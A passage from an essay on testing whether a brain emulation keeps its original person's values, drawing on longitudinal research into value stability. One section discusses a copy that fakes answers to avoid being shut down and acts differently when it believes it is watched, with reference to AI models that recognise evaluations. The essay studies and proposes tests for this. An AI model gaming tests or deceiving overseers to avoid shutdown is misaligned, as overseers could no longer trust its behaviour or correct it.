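| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 7 | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| 30 | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| 365 | 36.5% | 2.0% |

No realistic test in the first week could distinguish the copy whose values will stay close to Ines's from the one that will lose a third of its concern within a year.

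Some psychologists think personality corrects itself in roughly this way. *Life events and personality trait change* (Haehner, Krämer and colleagues, 2025) describes a theory in which a person's traits fluctuate around a genetically determined set-point that only strong influences can move permanently. A copy with the right set-point could stay close to Ines despite many small errors, but if the set-point were wrong, the same correction would steadily pull the copy away from her.

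Engineers who don't know the brain's update rules could also train artificial rules until the copy learns about as well as Ines does. Some critics of emulation research worry that this would produce something just like a person for half a minute that then gradually becomes less human. This training rewards the copy for learning well, which is easier than learning the way Ines would.

### How stable are people's own values?

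A copy's values shouldn't have to stay more constant than Ines's would have. Few researchers have followed adults long enough to measure how much a person's values change. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* identifies only two earlier studies that covered a large part of people's lives.

*Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) used 12 years of surveys of 1,599 Dutch people. The surveys measured how important each person considered nine values, such as security, power and benevolence. The researchers compared each person's ranking of the values in 2008 with their ranking in 2020, and the average correlation was 0.61. A person would score about that if three pairs of values swapped places in their ranking: first and fifth, sixth and eighth, and seventh and ninth. Millennials, the youngest group,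 averaged 0.48, and baby boomers averaged 0.64.

Leijen and colleagues also checked whether people who cared about a value more than others did still cared more in later surveys. The correlation between people's scores averaged 0.53 from one survey to the next and 0.44 over the full 12 years. Since the surveys were only one to three years apart, much of the gap between 0.53 and 1 is probably noise. Suppose all of it is, and that someone had made perfect copies of all 1,599 people in 2008. In 2020, the copies would correlate with their originals at about 0.53 if they had changed exactly as the originals did, and at about 0.44 if they hadn't changed at all. That difference would be easy to miss in a small survey.

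The other study, *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023), used surveys of two groups of Germans, one over 18 years and the other over 26. Their values kept changing until about age 40. As they got older, they cared more about other people and about order and tradition, and less about success and power. A copy of a 25-year-old that still had the same values 15 years later would probably no longer match its original.

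The values that matter most to someone usually change least. In *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* (2024), Lake, Bardi and colleagues surveyed 2,875 Australians twice, two years apart. Across 20 values, the average correlation between the two surveys was 0.55. Around the 80th percentile of importance, it was 0.77. Caring for the people close to you was an exception, with a correlation of only 0.50 at that level. Lake and colleagues suggest that social norms push people to act on this value regardless of how much it matters to them. Testers therefore can't assume that Ines's concern for her brother is especially stable just because it is strong.

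Major life events seem to change personality only slightly. Haehner and colleagues combined data from 196,256 participants in seven long-running surveys to study ten events, including marriage, divorce, unemployment and the death of a spouse. The average effect on personality traits was only 0.05 on a standardized scale. But these were traits such as conscientiousness, and a person can remain conscientious while changing the goals they work toward.

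War and terrorism have had clearer effects on values. According to *Exploring shifts in values among urban Senegalese*, young Israelis put more weight on tradition, power and security and less on benevolence during the 2006 war with Lebanon. Finnish adolescents cared more about security after the September 11 attacks, but their concern soon returned to its earlier level. *Basic personal values in the midst of the COVID-19 pandemic in Italy* cites other studies that found changes after serious illness, migration and a military mission. *Value incoherence precedes value change* cautions that such changes may be short-lived.

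All of these people had working update rules, so their stability doesn't show that a copy with faulty rules would be stable. Testers can still use that stability as a baseline for the copy. If Ines's copy stopped caring about her brother after an ordinary year, they would have good reason to suspect a fault.

### A new body and a different life

The copy might not have an ordinary year after the upload. Linssen and Koene expect uploading itself to shift a person's needs and goals, so they suggest giving the first tests immediately afterward, before the person's view of themselves has had time to change. Testing then is a sensible way to look for errors in the starting state, but it is also when wrong update rules have had the least time to affect the copy.

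Nobody has lived without a body, so there is no direct evidence of how losing one would affect someone's values. A lot would depend on what the builders replaced the body with. The copy's distress about an eviction might never build up if they left out the adrenal glands, which release stress hormones, or might never fade if they supplied those hormones at a constant level. In either case, the copy could reproduce every neuron correctly and still behave differently from Ines.

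The builders could also run the copy faster than real life. The memo estimates that about five times normal speed might be possible with current hardware. At that speed, the copy would go through a year of life, and a year's worth of drift, in 73 days. To the copy, her brother would seem to speak at a fifth of his usual pace, and phone calls with him might become tedious.

There could also be several copies. If three copies of Ines all want to pay this month's rent, only one can. Lake and colleagues note that acting on a value may strengthen it, so the copy that pays could end up caring more about her brother than the other two do, even though all three began with the same values.

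In the comments on *Four visions of transformative AI success* (Byrnes, 2024), one reader argues that even a perfect emulation wouldn't share its original's values, because love and family are tied to having a biological body. A digital copy wouldn't die easily, so it would have less need for other people's care. The reader adds that someone on a constant drip of cocaine would have different values despite having the same brain. The reply is that people who have been paralyzed all their lives can love, and that cocaine works by changing what the brain does. On this view, values come from the brain even when outside conditions alter them, just as torque comes from an engine even though throwing the engine into the ocean would change it.

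The disagreement is partly about which copy is meant. The reply seems right about a perfect emulation whose inputs resemble the original's, but the reader is thinking of a copy that leads a different kind of life. If values are what someone would choose across many situations, a perfect copy has Ines's values on its first day, even if digital life later changes them, because the same life would have changed hers, though this might not comfort her brother much. The example of paralysis is also weaker evidence than it appears, since a paralyzed person still has hormones, a stomach and a beating heart.

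### Telling real change from copying error

Suppose the copy is less generous after a year. Perhaps Ines would have become less generous too, life without a body changed the copy, or the builders made a mistake. Comparing the copy with Ines as she was on the day of the scan can't show which explanation is right.

Psychologists who study marriage and divorce face the same difficulty. In *The crucial role of comparison groups when studying life events*, van Scheppingen (2024) points out that measuring people before and after an event may capture changes that would have happened anyway. The remedy is to compare them with similar people who didn't go through the event.

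The best comparison for the copy would be Ines herself a year later, but the scan destroys her brain. Testers could instead follow a group of similar people who were not copied, and put copies of other people in different conditions. Suppose they measure generosity on a 100-point scale and get these invented results.

| Group | Average change after a year |
|---|---|
| Similar people whom nobody copied | +2 |
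| Copies with a realistic simulated body and an ordinary life | −8 |
| Copies without a body | −14 |

The originals would probably have gained about 2 points, so the copies with bodies ended up 10 points too low. Having no body lowered the other copies' scores by another 6 points. If the simulated lives of the copies with bodies were realistic enough, copying error is the likely cause of the 10-point gap. To find out whether the update rules are responsible, the testers could rerun the same copies with slightly different rules, all consistent with what neuroscientists know. If some of those copies gained 2 points, the rules would be the most likely cause.

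This works better for groups than for Ines alone. Suppose changes among people who weren't copied have a standard deviation of 6 points. About one in 20 of them would lose 8 points or more, so one copy that lost 8 might still be accurate. If 25 copies lost 8 points on average, chance would be a very poor explanation, because their average would be more than eight standard errors below the expected gain.

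Haehner and colleagues recommend measuring people more than twice, because change isn't always steady. They also recommend starting before the event, because people can change in anticipation of it. For example, someone who expects to be scanned next month may already be giving away her savings.

Researchers could test the update rules more directly in worms. They could raise genetically identical worms in the same conditions, scan some on the first day of adulthood, and scan the rest several days later. They would then run models of the younger worms through the same period and check whether the models' connections and food preferences came to resemble those of the older worms. A model with fixed connections would be a useful control.

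### A copy that wants to pass

Ines's copy would know about the tests. It would remember agreeing to the scan and, if the researchers had tested her beforehand, her answers. It might also expect the researchers to shut down any copy that failed. Even if it no longer cared about her brother, it could repeat exactly what she had said.

Linssen and Koene note that people taking psychological tests sometimes try to look better or worse than they are, and that test designers can include checks for exaggeration and inconsistency. Those checks work best on people who are making things up, which a copy with Ines's memories wouldn't have to do.

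The testers could use situations that Ines had never faced, and disguise some of them as ordinary events. They could also restart the copy from the same state many times and vary only whether it believed that anyone was watching. If it paid the rent only when it thought it was being watched, that would suggest it was paying to pass the test. They could look at its simulated neurons too, since the copy would probably find it harder to fake the neural activity behind Ines's worry than to say it was worried. But they would need to have identified that activity in Ines before the scan.

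A dishonest answer wouldn't prove that the copy was inaccurate, because Ines might also lie if she thought the wrong answer would end her life. Testers who rejected her copy for lying under that threat could be rejecting it for a trait it shares with her.

Current AI models raise a similar problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) advises reading its alignment results alongside signs that the model recognizes tests, and Transformer quotes the testing group Apollo as saying that low rates of misbehavior were therefore not substantial evidence either way.

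### Are emulations a safer kind of AI?

Byrnes gives the most direct version of the hope that a mind modeled on a human brain would be safer than other AI. Developers would emulate unusually decent people, then make the emulations more capable by speeding them up, adjusting them and adding virtual neurons. Byrnes argues that if humans can make decisions we would be happy with, their emulations can in principle make the same decisions, and that if humans can't, we are in trouble whatever we build.

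This argument is strong for perfect copies of well-chosen people but much weaker for imperfect ones. It weakens further with every neuron the developers add, because no human has ever had the resulting brain. Byrnes doesn't expect emulation to arrive before artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities), and favors giving such an AI the better parts of human social instincts without copying any particular person.

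The memo expresses more doubt that a copy would keep the same values. If small chemical changes can alter someone's personality, making that person far more intelligent could alter it much more. According to the memo, it is quite possible that an uploaded person would effectively be drunk or insane. Even a perfect copy of a trustworthy person might not stay trustworthy in the strange circumstances of being an emulation.

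It also argues that developers can see much more of what happens inside a language model than inside an emulation, and will have put far more work into testing the language model. This argument seems less convincing. Researchers could record every simulated neuron in an emulation too, and being able to read a system's internal signals doesn't mean anyone can predict what it will do, as the CoinRun agent's critic showed.

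Practical problems may matter more in the near term. The memo estimates that one human emulation would need about 20,000 high-end AI chips and cost $40,000 an hour to run. It also estimates that building the first one would take at least several months after AGI arrives, and more likely over a year. By then AI systems could do most of the same work far more cheaply.

Researchers might still find an emulation useful as a working example of human values. The memo replies that language models have already learned much about human values from human writing, and that interviewing people doesn't require killing them. But a model can learn what people value without coming to value it, so this reply is stronger for researchers who want a description of human values than for those who want to find out how a brain comes to care about anything. The memo doesn't assess what emulations could contribute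 in the longer term.

Someone who wanted to rely on Ines's copy despite these doubts could limit how long it ran. Restarting it from its tested state every morning would give its update rules only a day to go wrong, so the first-day tests would be much better evidence of how it would behave. But the copy would lose whatever it had learned the day before, so it couldn't spend a week thinking about what her sister had said.
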